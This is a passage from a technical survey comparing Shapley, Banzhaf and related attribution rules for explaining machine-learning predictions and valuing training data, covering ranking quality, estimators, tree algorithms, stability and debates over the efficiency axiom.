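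Li and colleagues use this result to explain when semivalues rank features well. If a game is additive, sorting the features by score gives the highest possible inclusion AUC. Ranking by a semivalue therefore amounts to approximating the game with an additive one and finding the best order for the approximation. That order may be poor for the original game if the approximation misses important interactions.

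All this assumes that we sort by signed scores. People who want the largest effects in either direction sort by absolute value, as Kwon and Zou do. Adding a constant to every score can then change the order, so a wrong total can matter even when every difference between scores is correct. In the game from Naudot and colleagues with Banzhaf scores of −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, all three features tie in absolute value. The Shapley scores of −1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 are each lower by 1/12, which puts feature 1 first.

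### WeightedSHAP

Kwon and Zou's method, WeightedSHAP, tries several semivalues and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user chooses. In their main experiments, they sort the features by absolute score and reveal them one at a time. At each step, they take the absolute difference between the model's output and its expected output given the features revealed so far. The sum of these differences is the *recovery error*, and lower is better.

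They first show that the Shapley value can choose the wrong feature even when there are only two. One of their models is 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the output is −0.5. Knowing only x₁, we would expect 2.1, which is off by 2.6. Knowing only x₂, we would expect −3.8, which is off by 3.3. So x₁ should come first, but the Shapley scores are 2.7 for x₁ and −3.2 for x₂, which puts x₂ first by absolute value.

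However, the choice of measure determines the result of this comparison in advance. With two features, the error after revealing one is the absolute leave-one-out score of the other, so no rule can do better than sorting by absolute leave-one-out score.

A larger simulation uses a linear model trained on 100 features. Every pair of features has a correlation of 0.6, and only the first 20 features directly affect the outcome. The table gives averages over 100 test inputs. The last column measures how far the estimated scores were from the exact ones.

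| Rule | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

Kwon and Zou conclude that leave-one-out scores are the most informative about the prediction but the hardest to estimate, so a weighted mean of scores across all subset sizes is a good compromise.

In the WeightedSHAP experiments on real data, the candidates are the stand-alone worth, leave-one-out and ten Beta Shapley values, ranging from α = 16, β = 1 to α = 1, β = 32. (The paper mentions 13 candidates but lists only these 12.) For each input, WeightedSHAP chooses the candidate with the lowest recovery error, which is also the error reported in the results. Because the Shapley value is one of the candidates, WeightedSHAP can't have a higher recovery error than the Shapley value on any input, provided both use the same estimates.

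Choosing a rule separately for each input can produce a large improvement even if no rule is better than the others overall. Suppose one rule has an error of 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the rest, and a second rule has the reverse. Each has an average error of 2, but choosing the better rule for each input lowers the average to 1. In the simulation, the two fixed rules are much closer to each other than to WeightedSHAP, so much of the improvement may come from choosing separately for each input.

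The procedure is legitimate if the user wants a low recovery error, because computing that error requires only the model's outputs. Choosing the weights also adds little computation. On one dataset, it took 0.18 seconds per input, compared with 20.7 seconds for estimating the marginal contributions. But a method that picked the best of the Shapley order and a dozen random orders would also never do worse than the Shapley value, so the comparison provides little evidence about efficiency.

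WeightedSHAP uses a semivalue for each explanation, but it is not itself a semivalue because its weights depend on the game, which breaks linearity. A feature's scores for two inputs may therefore come from different weights, which makes them hard to compare.

Kwon and Zou also tested WeightedSHAP on four regression and eight classification datasets, one of them synthetic. They tripled the number of features in the real datasets by adding artificial ones correlated with the originals. Besides the recovery error, they measured how well the revealed features predicted the true outcomes, which the algorithm does not use when it chooses weights. WeightedSHAP usually did better than the Shapley value here too.

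On a dataset about aerofoil noise, WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten features. The Shapley order never reached an error that low, even with all the features revealed. Since every order gives the same predictions at that point, the ten features must have predicted the outcome better than the full set did. A low error here therefore does not simply mean that the order recovers the model's prediction.

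Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution. When they evaluated the methods by removing the top features first, they chose the weights with a different measure, and they report that no single method does well in both evaluations.

The closest later test supports this. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) explained decision trees trained on nine datasets, using 200 inputs from each, and picked the best of several Beta Shapley values for each input. Their *insertion* measure is the average output when only the top features are present. Their *deletion* measure is the average output when only the bottom features are present, and lower is better. The Beta Shapley value that did best on insertion often did not do best on deletion.

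*Social Ranking for Feature Selection* (2025) notes that other recent studies question whether the Shapley value ranks features well by their relevance for building simplified models.

### Dropping linearity as well

Li and colleagues blame linearity for poor rankings. They prove that with three or more features, we can divide the possible orders into at least two classes so that, whichever class we pick, we can change any game to put all the orders with the highest inclusion AUC in that class without changing any Shapley score. We therefore can't tell from the Shapley scores alone which class to choose an order from.

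For example, a three-feature game worth 100 for {1} and {2, 3}, −100 for {2} and {1, 3}, and 0 for every other subset has Shapley scores of 0 for all three features. Suppose this game is added to the price of the flat, with the balcony as feature 1, the view as feature 2 and the parking space as feature 3. By linearity, the flat's scores are still 20, 40 and 15. Before the change, the Shapley order (view, balcony, parking) had the highest inclusion AUC, 165. After it, that order gets 65, while balcony, view, parking gets 245.

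Li and colleagues also give an example of two four-feature games in which the Shapley order is the best possible for each game separately. When the games are added, the Shapley scores are 0.25, −3.25, −2.75 and −1.25. The resulting order has an inclusion AUC of −30, the lowest of all 24 orders, while the best order has an AUC of 0.

They attribute this to adding scores from different games, but the choice of weights also matters, because the Banzhaf value is linear too and does much better in the same game. It gives features 1 and 3 a score of 1.875 each and the other two −0.625 each, so its order gets between −7 and −2, depending on how we break the ties.

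As an alternative, Li and colleagues fit an additive model to the game by minimising

Σ | v(S) − b − Σ xᵢ |ᵖ,

where every subset counts equally and the xᵢ are the scores. With p = 2 this gives the Banzhaf value. A larger p puts more emphasis on the largest errors, and p = ∞ means minimising the largest error alone. If several fits are equally good, the rule uses the scores with the smallest sum of squares. For every p above 1, these *p-norm* rules satisfy symmetry and the dummy-player condition, but with more than two features only p = 2 is linear. None of them requires efficiency.

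Dropping linearity can improve the order but doesn't guarantee a good one. In the altered flat game, the p-norm rule with p = ∞ gives the balcony −10, the view 10 and the parking space 15. The resulting order gets 235, compared with 65 for the Shapley order and a best possible 245. But in the added game alone, every p-norm rule with p above 1 gives all three features 0, as does the Shapley value.

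Li and colleagues compared the rules on 12 datasets, using small gradient-boosted tree models and 100 inputs per dataset. The table shows the average inclusion AUC. The p-norm column gives the AUC for the best of five values of p, and the Beta Shapley column gives it for the best of ten candidates, one of which is the Shapley value.

| Dataset | Best p-norm | Egalitarian least core | Banzhaf | Best Beta Shapley |
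|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture phases | 10.82 | 10.19 | 10.32 | 10.28 |
| Theorem proving | 33.68 | 30.08 | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| Wave energy | 18.09 | 17.16 | 17.77 | 17.65 |
| Jannis | 27.27 | 25.19 | 24.53 | 24.21 |
| Spam | 26.74 | 26.14 | 26.67 | 26.83 |
| Superconductors | 31.67 | 31.95 | 31.58 | 31.64 |
| Letters | 2.59 | 2.14 | 1.85 | 1.44 |
| Handwritten digits | 4.84 | 4.82 | 4.78 | 4.52 |
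| Eye state | 4.40 | 4.06 | 4.35 | 4.44 |
| White wine | 2.89 | 2.79 | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| Elevators | 8.04 | 8.15 | 8.01 | 8.12 |
| Credit | 3.38 | 3.13 | 3.37 | 3.36 |

A p-norm rule came first on eight datasets. Choosing the best p after seeing the results favours these rules, but the rule with p = 5 alone also beat the methods in both linear columns on eight datasets. Several of the differences are small, and no rule was best on every dataset. The Banzhaf value beat the best Beta Shapley value on eight datasets, so it must have beaten the Shapley value on at least those eight.

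We can make any set of these scores efficient by adding an equal share of the shortfall to each score, which changes neither their order nor the inclusion AUC. Li and colleagues conclude that experiments have shown efficiency to be unfavourable, but those experiments compare weights and fitting methods, so they can't show that efficient scores rank features badly.

Efficiency matters to the ranking when we impose it on a nonlinear rule. The egalitarian least core requires efficiency during the optimisation, which can change the order of the features, whereas a correction afterwards cannot. Even so, this rule came first on two datasets.

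Li, Yu and Low also drop linearity, but they search for a good set of features directly instead of fitting an additive model. Their method, TreeGrad-Ranker, starts each feature with a probability of 1/2 of being present, then adjusts the probabilities step by step to raise the expected output with the chosen features and lower the expected output with the remaining ones. A feature's score is the average, over all steps, of how strongly its probability affects half the difference between the two outputs.

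After one step, the scores are the Banzhaf values, which in the six-feature game are 0.625 for each of the five features and 1 for the sixth. With the settings from the paper's experiments, the first step raises all the probabilities to 1. Each later step then contributes a value of 5 to the average for each of the five and 1 for the sixth. After 100 steps, the scores are about 4.96 and 1, so the five rank first, as they do under the Shapley value.

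In the experiments on decision trees, TreeGrad-Ranker clearly beat the Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values on insertion. Li, Yu and Low claim in their abstract that it was also significantly better on deletion, but in their discussion of the results they call it only competitive.

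## What do Banzhaf-based explainers gain?

Researchers who prefer the Banzhaf value to the Shapley value cite speed and stability as well as better rankings. The speed and stability come from using a fair coin toss to decide whether each feature is present, although newer methods have given the Shapley value much of both.

### Reusing every evaluation

To estimate Banzhaf scores, toss a fair coin for every feature, evaluate v on the subset S that comes up, and repeat. The estimate for feature i is

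(average of v(S) over the samples with i) − (average of v(S) over the samples without i).

The coin for i is independent of the other coins, so the other features form a uniformly random subset in both groups. Every evaluation therefore enters one of the two averages for every feature. Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia introduced this estimator in *Data Banzhaf* and called the idea *maximum sample reuse*.

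For the flat priced at 375, the four subsets with the balcony are worth 42.5 on average and the four without it are worth 22.5, so the balcony scores 20. The same eight subsets give the view a score of 52.5 − 12.5 = 40 and the parking space a score of 40 − 25 = 15.

People often estimate Shapley scores by sampling random orderings of the features. An ordering of n features takes about n evaluations and gives one marginal contribution per feature. Suppose there are 100 features, all worths lie between 0 and 1, and we want a 95% chance that every score is within 0.05 of its true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 6,600 orderings are enough, which take about 660,000 evaluations. Banzhaf scores can be estimated with sample reuse, which uses each evaluation for every feature's score. This gives the same guarantee with about 6,600 evaluations, provided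 that each feature is in about half of the samples.

All weighted Banzhaf values can be estimated as a difference between two plain averages. Wang and Jia state that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with this property, but their argument still works if each player joins the sampled subset independently with probability τ instead of 1/2. The Shapley value can't be estimated this way. A single sampling distribution would have to give each subset of size s a probability proportional to pₛ₋₁ for its members' scores and to pₛ for everyone else's, so pₛ/pₛ₋₁ would have to be the same for every s. With three players, the Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the ratios are 1/2 and 2.

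These guarantees cover the worst case, and sample reuse can do badly in easy cases. The parking space always adds 15, so a single marginal contribution gives its exact score. But if the first two sampled subsets are the full set and the empty set, sample reuse estimates all three features' scores at 75.

### Fitting an additive model

Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, replaced the averages with a regression. They choose scores xᵢ to minimise

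Σ [ v(S) − Σ ±xᵢ/2 ]²,

where the sign is plus if feature i is in S and minus if it is not. If the outer sum covers all subsets, the solution is the Banzhaf value. Kernel Banzhaf fits the same model to a random sample of subsets, and whenever it draws a subset it also evaluates the complement. Unlike Kernel SHAP, it needs no weights and no efficiency constraint.

The following table shows the median error for tree-based models with 20 evaluations per feature. The error is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true scores.

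| Dataset | Features | Separate marginal contributions | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| Android malware | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

Sample reuse had the highest median error on all eight datasets in the study, although Wang and Jia had found that it converged faster than separate marginal contributions in a test with ten training examples. In an additive game, sample reuse with m evaluations has an expected error of about (n − 1)/m, because the other features' contributions act as noise. With m = 20n, this is just under 0.05, which explains why the eight medians lie between 0.037 and 0.055. Given enough different subsets, a regression fits an additive game exactly, so it has no such error.

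Sampling complements helps further. For the flat, the full set is worth 75 more than the empty set, the balcony alone is worth 35 less than the other two features together, and the view alone is worth 5 more than the other two. The regression then solves

b + s + p = 75, b − s − p = −35, s − b − p = 5,

which gives exactly 20, 40 and 15 from six evaluations. The interaction between the balcony and the view causes no error, because it affects each difference as if half of it belonged to each feature. Kernel SHAP gets the same scores from the same six evaluations if it also samples complements, so this saving does not come from dropping efficiency.

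### Estimators for every semivalue

Efficiency can make estimation easier. The regression for a general semivalue finds only the differences between scores, so we also need their total. For the Shapley value, efficiency lets us compute the total from two evaluations, but for most other semivalues we have to estimate it, which adds another source of error. The Banzhaf value is an exception because Kernel Banzhaf's regression gives the scores directly.

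In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) avoid the problem for all semivalues. They fit a simple model f to the sampled worths, calculate the scores of f exactly, and reuse samples only to estimate the scores of the remainder, v − f. Semivalues are linear, so the two sets of scores add up to the scores of v. The better f fits, the smaller the remainder and its sampling error. To keep the estimates unbiased, they fit f on nine tenths of the samples, estimate the remainder's scores on the other tenth, and repeat until each tenth has been held out once.

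Their results compare the Shapley and Banzhaf values directly. The table shows the mean error, measured as before, with 40 evaluations per feature on datasets with at least 30 features.

| Estimator | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-based f, with correction | 0.00009 | 0.00006 |
| Linear f, with correction | 0.00032 | 0.00015 |
| One Sample Fits All | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Weighted sampling lift | 0.006 | 0.155 |

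How hard Banzhaf scores are to estimate compared with Shapley values depends heavily on the estimator. They are slightly easier with the two new estimators, but much harder with weighted sampling lift, an older method that reweights marginal contributions. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* analyses another estimator, which draws equally many subsets of every size. If marginal contributions vary equally at every size, its formula gives Banzhaf estimates 5.7 times the variance of Shapley estimates with 100 players.

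Averaged over 12 semivalues, the tree-based method's error was 390 times lower than the best earlier method's in the comparison. For the Shapley value, which already had good estimators, its error was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, an improved version of Kernel SHAP. Kernel Banzhaf remains useful as the linear fit for Banzhaf scores, but the tree-based fit is now more accurate on average.

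A 2026 paper, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, uses "efficiency" in the statistical sense of low variance, not in the sense of scores adding up. It shows that the main error of many estimators depends only on how they sample subsets and which function they use to approximate v. Its estimator, EASE, uses a first batch of samples to choose both, and had lower errors than existing methods for several probabilistic values.

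### Decision trees

For decision trees, we can calculate Shapley and Banzhaf values exactly, without sampling. When a feature is absent, a common approach is to follow both branches at its splits and weight them by the proportion of training examples that went each way. A leaf's contribution to v(S) is then its output multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path to it. If the feature is present, the factor is 1 if the input follows the path at that feature's splits and 0 otherwise. If the feature is absent, the factor is the proportion of training examples that followed the path at those splits.

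With independent coin tosses, the average of this product is the product of the averages, so an algorithm can carry a single number down the tree. Shapley weights depend on subset size, so the usual algorithms carry a separate number for each size. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the original TreeSHAP algorithm takes time proportional to TLD². *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to TLD for Shapley values and TL for Banzhaf values.

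The paper compares its Banzhaf algorithm with the SHAP package. The last column shows the average number of swaps needed to turn one rule's ten highest-ranked features into the other's.

| Model | Maximum depth | Banzhaf time | SHAP time | Swaps in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey, boosted trees | 4 | 50 s | 2 min 56 s | 0.34 |
| Flight delays, boosted trees | 10 | 13 min 18 s | 1 h 50 min | 3.08 |
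| Health survey, single tree | 40 | 3.6 s | 43 s | 4.33 |
| Flight delays, single tree | 100 | 14 min 28 s | 5 h 9 min | 6.39 |

The Banzhaf algorithm was about 21 times faster on the deepest tree, but no faster on a small housing dataset with a single tree of depth 10.

Karczmarz and colleagues hypothesised that the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank features identically for tree ensembles, and attributed the disagreements in deep trees largely to rounding errors in the Shapley calculations. In an artificial tree where only one feature matters, such errors did overwhelm the Shapley scores at a depth of about 50, while the errors in the Banzhaf scores were negligible. But genuine disagreement also becomes more likely with depth, because the two values can differ only when more than two features interact, which requires a tree of depth three or more.

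Averages over many inputs can hide these differences. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that the differences disappear if the features are independent, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing a given feature from 0 to 1 always moves the output in the same direction. Every semivalue then gives a feature the same average absolute score over all inputs, which is half the average change in output from flipping that feature. This may help explain why their charts of average importance looked the same for several models.

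The gap in numerical accuracy has since narrowed. In 2026, Li, Yu and Low introduced a Shapley algorithm for trees alongside TreeGrad-Ranker, with errors up to 10¹⁵ times smaller than those of Linear TreeShap, an earlier algorithm of equal theoretical speed. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) uses the fact that the Shapley value is an average of weighted Banzhaf values. For any fixed probability τ that a feature is present, the factors still multiply, so the method computes weighted Banzhaf scores at a few chosen values of τ (eight were enough in practice) and combines them.

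The paper measures numerical error as the difference between the sum of the Shapley scores and the prediction gap. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32, while the new method remained stable. Banzhaf scores can still be faster to compute because they need only one value of τ, but rounding error is no longer a good reason to avoid Shapley scores for deep trees.

### Noise in the value of training data

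The strongest theoretical argument for the Banzhaf value's stability comes from *Data Banzhaf*, where the players are training examples rather than features, and v(S) is the accuracy on held-out data of a model trained only on S. Training a neural network involves random choices, so training twice on the same S can give different accuracies.

Wang and Jia scored images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in the random choices made during training. They measured agreement between the runs' rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

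The explanation uses a *safety margin*, which concerns pairs of players i and j where, for every subset size, replacing j with i raises v by at least some amount d on average. A rule's safety margin is the smallest change to the worths that can make the rule tie such a pair or reverse their order. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 2ⁿ worths.

In the formula for the difference between two players' scores, the weights pₛ + pₛ₊₁ sum to 1 over all the subsets. The most damaging change concentrates on subsets with large weights. Equal weights leave no such targets, so the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. With ten players, its margin is 2.7 times the Shapley value's and 16 times that of leave-one-out. (The published margins are all too large by a factor of √2. For leave-one-out, the paper gives d, but lowering one worth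 by d/2 and raising another by d/2 already produces a tie, and this change has size d/√2. The ratios are unaffected.)

With 100 players, the Banzhaf margin is about eight trillion times the Shapley margin, but this ratio exaggerates the practical difference. Both margins are calculated for errors in the worths chosen by an adversary, which Wang and Jia acknowledge may be too pessimistic. If the errors are instead independent with standard deviation σ, the difference between two exact Shapley scores has an error of only about 0.02σ. Exact scores under either rule would average away most of the noise.

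Training a model on every subset is impractical, so the choice of estimator also affects how stable the scores are. With n training examples and m evaluations, noise of size σ gives each score an error of about 2σ/√m under sample reuse, but σ√(2n/m) under random orderings. When n = 2,000, the second error is about 32 times larger. Some of the Banzhaf value's stability in practice may therefore come from reusing evaluations rather than from the safety margin.

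### Beta Shapley and later tests on training data

Kwon and Zou's original experiments with Beta Shapley used training methods without randomness, such as logistic regression. Wang and Jia tested four versions of Beta Shapley on neural networks, where the noise is larger. They flipped 10% of the labels in each dataset and looked for the flipped labels among the lowest-scoring 10% of examples.

Numerical problems ruled out Beta Shapley on four of the 13 datasets. On the other nine, the version with α = 4 and β = 1, which gives more weight to small subsets, found mislabelled examples better than the Shapley value on four and worse on five. The version with α = 1 and β = 16, which gives more weight to large subsets, did worse on all nine. These results support Kwon and Zou's case against relying on large subsets, but not a general advantage of Beta Shapley over the Shapley value.

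The Banzhaf value did best on six of the 13 datasets. When Wang and Jia used its scores to decide how often to show each example during training, the resulting models had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13.

Sample reuse is also not always the best way to estimate Banzhaf scores for training data. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) goes back to random orderings and weights the contribution of a player who joins s others by n × C(n − 1, s)/2ⁿ⁻¹. (The printed formula sums over all orderings where it should average.) With 100 players, this weight is about 8 in the middle of an ordering and almost 0 at the ends, so many contributions barely affect the estimate. But evaluating a whole ordering takes little computation for a nearest-neighbour classifier, because it only involves tracking the k closest examples as new ones are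 added.

### Does stability matter for features?

When we explain a fixed model with a fixed baseline, evaluating the same subset twice usually gives the same output. Training noise has no role, and a larger safety margin offers little benefit. Noise can enter if we fill in absent features with randomly drawn reference values. We can keep this noise from differing between subsets by using the same reference values for all of them, but the scores still depend on which values we drew.

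Liu and colleagues added random noise to v in feature games and found that Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate estimator at low noise levels, while sample reuse was about as accurate at high ones. Every method in this test estimated the Banzhaf value, so the test doesn't show that Banzhaf scores are more stable than Shapley scores.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* shows that retraining with a few extra examples can also shift Shapley scores considerably, even if the tree's splits stay the same. The method works for Banzhaf scores too, but we can't use the safety margin to tell whether Shapley or Banzhaf scores would shift less, because new data changes many worths together in a structured way.

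### Tracing a statement to its context

When a language model answers a question using supplied documents, users may want to know which passages led to a statement. In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the Banzhaf value for this. As Li and colleagues describe it, the players are parts of the context, and v(S) is the probability that the model generates the statement when it sees only the parts in S. We can compute this probability without randomly sampling text, so stability against noise is again less important than keeping the number of evaluations low, since each one requires running the model.

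The most accurate general estimators may not be the best choice when evaluations are few. Witter and colleagues report that their tree-based method does worse than Kernel SHAP with few samples. Proxy SPEX, another method from 2025, also fits trees to v but keeps only the most influential terms. It does better than Kernel SHAP with up to about five evaluations per player, and worse with larger budgets.

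Banzhaf scores can be misleadingly low when passages repeat the same information, and more evaluations can't fix this. If any one of ten passages is enough to raise the statement's probability from 0 to 1, as in an OR game, each has a Banzhaf score of only about 0.002. A user who sees these scores could conclude that the context hardly mattered, although the model would never have made the statement without it.

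Li and colleagues note that inclusion AUC also applies to passages. But they compared their p-norm rules with the Banzhaf value on the features of tree models, so their results don't show which method would work better for passages.

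## Does adding up make an explanation faithful?

Scores can add up to the prediction gap and still mislead. A user can check the sum against two model outputs, but also needs a suitable game and scores relevant to their question. Whether the game is suitable depends on which output it describes and how it treats absent features. The scores' relevance depends on what the user wants to know, which might be which features account for a price or how the price would respond to a change in one of them. Efficiency guarantees only that the scores add up, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

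### The case for efficiency

Il Idrissi and colleagues defend the efficiency axiom under the heading "Efficiency is all you need". In their account, building an explanation takes three choices: a quantity to explain, a game in which the full set of features is worth that quantity, and a rule that turns the game into scores. Shapley's axioms constrain only the rule, so they cannot correct a poorly chosen game. They consider efficiency the most important axiom because it ties the scores to the quantity being explained. On this view, SHAP appealed to people mainly because it breaks down a prediction, and less because of its particular way of averaging.

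The same method works for quantities other than predictions. Suppose a model outputs X₁ + X₂, where the two features are independent and each has variance 1. The model does not use a third feature, X₃, which has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. To find out where the output's variance comes from, let v(S) be the share of it we can predict from the features in S.

| Rule | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
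| Shapley | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.68 |

X₃ gets a Shapley score of 0.16 because knowing it helps us predict X₁. Proportional marginal effects, which Herin and colleagues introduced in 2024, start from the loss caused by removing features from the full set, and removing X₃ causes no loss.

The Shapley score is misleading for someone checking whether the model uses X₃, even though the three scores sum to exactly 1. Efficiency does not determine which rule to use, since the Shapley value and proportional marginal effects both have it. Il Idrissi and colleagues accept that the choice of rule can matter but consider the choice of game more important. Their argument shows that efficiency is necessary for a breakdown, but does not show that it is sufficient.

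### The case against efficiency

The same part of a model's output can be credited to several features, whereas a dollar paid to one partner cannot also go to another. In the flat priced at 360, removing the balcony, the view or the lift lowers the price by 60, so we can report an effect of 60 for each without contradiction. The Shapley score of 20 is not the effect of adding or removing any feature, since those effects are all either 0 or 60. Each score is 20 only because the three scores must be equal and add up to 60.

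Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues make a related objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Completeness, their word for efficiency, makes the scores sum to a meaningful total, but that total generally has little to do with how the output would change if a feature changed.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) is another prominent critique. Li and colleagues cite it for doubts about linearity, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite it for simple models whose exact SHAP scores conflict with human intuition.

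### Two models with the same score

People use Shapley scores to judge how an output would respond to a change. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took a score near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. They prove that such inferences can fail for any method that is complete and linear.

They use *linear* in a narrower sense than game theorists do. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, a linear method must give each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP does this in the marginal game, and so does Integrated Gradients, which is also complete for sufficiently smooth models. When a model is additive in this way, completeness and linearity together fix each feature's score as its function's value at the explained input minus that function's average over the baseline.

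Suppose a flat's price depends only on its floor area, and we explain the price of a 100 m² flat against a 50 m² baseline. Two models give the following prices, with straight lines between the points.

| Floor area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m² | 300 | 300 |
| 90 m² | 290 | 310 |
| 100 m² | 300 | 300 |
| 110 m² | 310 | 290 |

The prediction gap is 0 in both models, so floor area scores 0 in both. But an extra square metre raises the price by 1 in model A and lowers it by 1 in model B. The score can also change to 100 if we change model A's price for the 50 m² flat to 200, even though its prices for flats of around 100 m² stay the same.

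The general proof works in the same way. It keeps any chosen behaviour near the explained input and adds a straight piece further away, with a slope that produces whatever score we want. This requires two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour nearby with straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough neural networks satisfy this, but linear models do not, and for them most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour correctly.

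The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and must decide, possibly at random, between two behaviours, such as a rising and a falling price. The *specificity* is the lowest chance of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and the *sensitivity* is the lowest chance among models with the second. The theorem is that the two sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. This holds for models A and B because the user sees the same score for both. If the user answers "falling" with probability h, the answer is correct with probability 1 − h for model A and h for model B.

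This is a worst-case result, and a user might still be right about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case with a single feature, x. One version uses models of the form ax² − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of these models. (The proof needs x to average 0 over the baseline, a condition missing from the published statement.)

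If a = 1 and x² averages 0.6 over the baseline, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output is 0.6, so the score is −0.6. The slope at x = 1 is +1, so raising x slightly increases the output, though a reader might conclude the opposite from the negative score.

### Is completeness or linearity to blame?

Li and colleagues attribute the theorem to linearity. A linear rule cannot distinguish two games if it gives every player zero in the game formed by subtracting one from the other, and they argue that linearity makes the set of such differences too large.

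A linear method can still tell models A and B apart. The gradient, the slope of the output at the explained input, is linear but not complete, and it is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

Completeness alone does not prevent a rule from revealing the slope either, if there are at least two features. Suppose the flats also have a front door whose colour has no effect on either model's output. A rule could give floor area half the gap plus the slope, and door colour half the gap minus the slope. The scores would be 1 and −1 in model A, and −1 and 1 in model B, so they would add up to the gap of 0 in each case and still reveal the slope. The rule is absurd because it gives credit to door colour, but it shows that the theorem needs linearity as well as completeness.

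Dropping either property does not help someone who keeps SHAP's marginal game. Every subset of features is worth 0 in both models, so any rule that depends only on the game, including the Banzhaf value, the least core and Li and colleagues' nonlinear rules, gives the same scores for both. The same is true of the models in the general proof, which are additive and have scores of 0 throughout. We lose the information about the slope when we turn the model into a game, before we apply any rule.

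A game with a different baseline can still distinguish the two models. If the baseline flat has 105 m² instead of 50 m², floor area scores 300 − 305 = −5 in model A and 300 − 295 = 5 in model B. These scores are efficient and show which model's price rises with area. The theorem does not apply because the baseline now lies inside the neighbourhood the user cares about.

One drawback of completeness is that a complete score cannot measure a model's local slope. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that, for piecewise linear models, complete scores cannot depend only on the local slopes. If every square metre of a flat costs 3, the slope is the same at 100 m² and at 110 m², but with a baseline of 50 m² a complete score has to be 150 for the first flat and 180 for the second.

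### What the experiments compare

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset, explained 20 test inputs, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then tried to tell from the scores whether raising the feature gives a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

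SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tabular tasks, gradients, SmoothGrad (an averaged version of gradients) and LIME did much better. These three methods use only inputs near the one being explained. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of completeness, because the three local methods are incomplete and also avoid distant baselines. The experiments included no method, such as the Banzhaf value, that is incomplete but uses a distant baseline. The image results also show that being incomplete and local is not enough.

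Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering questions about nearby inputs by running the model on them. Predicting the price of a 101 m² flat with each model is enough to distinguish models A and B. Harder questions take more evaluations. Suppose we want to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

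### Adding up and removing features

Users may instead want to know what happens when a feature is absent. Naudot and colleagues compare four rules on seven principles. One of these, *counterfactuality*, requires a feature's score to be positive if removing the feature from the full set lowers the output, negative if removing it raises the output, and 0 if removing it changes nothing.

The table covers four of the principles and shows which rules satisfy each one in every game. The Owen value, in the last row, applies the Shapley value in two stages, first between preset groups of features and then within each group.

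| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Counterfactuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Banzhaf | no | yes | yes | no |
| Owen | yes | no | yes | no |

No efficient rule could have a "yes" in the last column. Suppose that either of two features is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Removing one while the other is present changes nothing, so counterfactuality requires both scores to be 0, but efficiency requires them to sum to 1.

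Giving up efficiency is not enough to get such scores, however. In one of Naudot and colleagues' examples, feature 1 alone is worth 1, features 2 and 3 together are worth 1, and every other subset is worth 0. All three Shapley scores are 0, so they add up to the correct total, yet removing feature 1 from the full set raises the output from 0 to 1. The Banzhaf scores are also all 0. Only leave-one-out shows the effect of removing feature 1, with scores of −1, 0 and 0.

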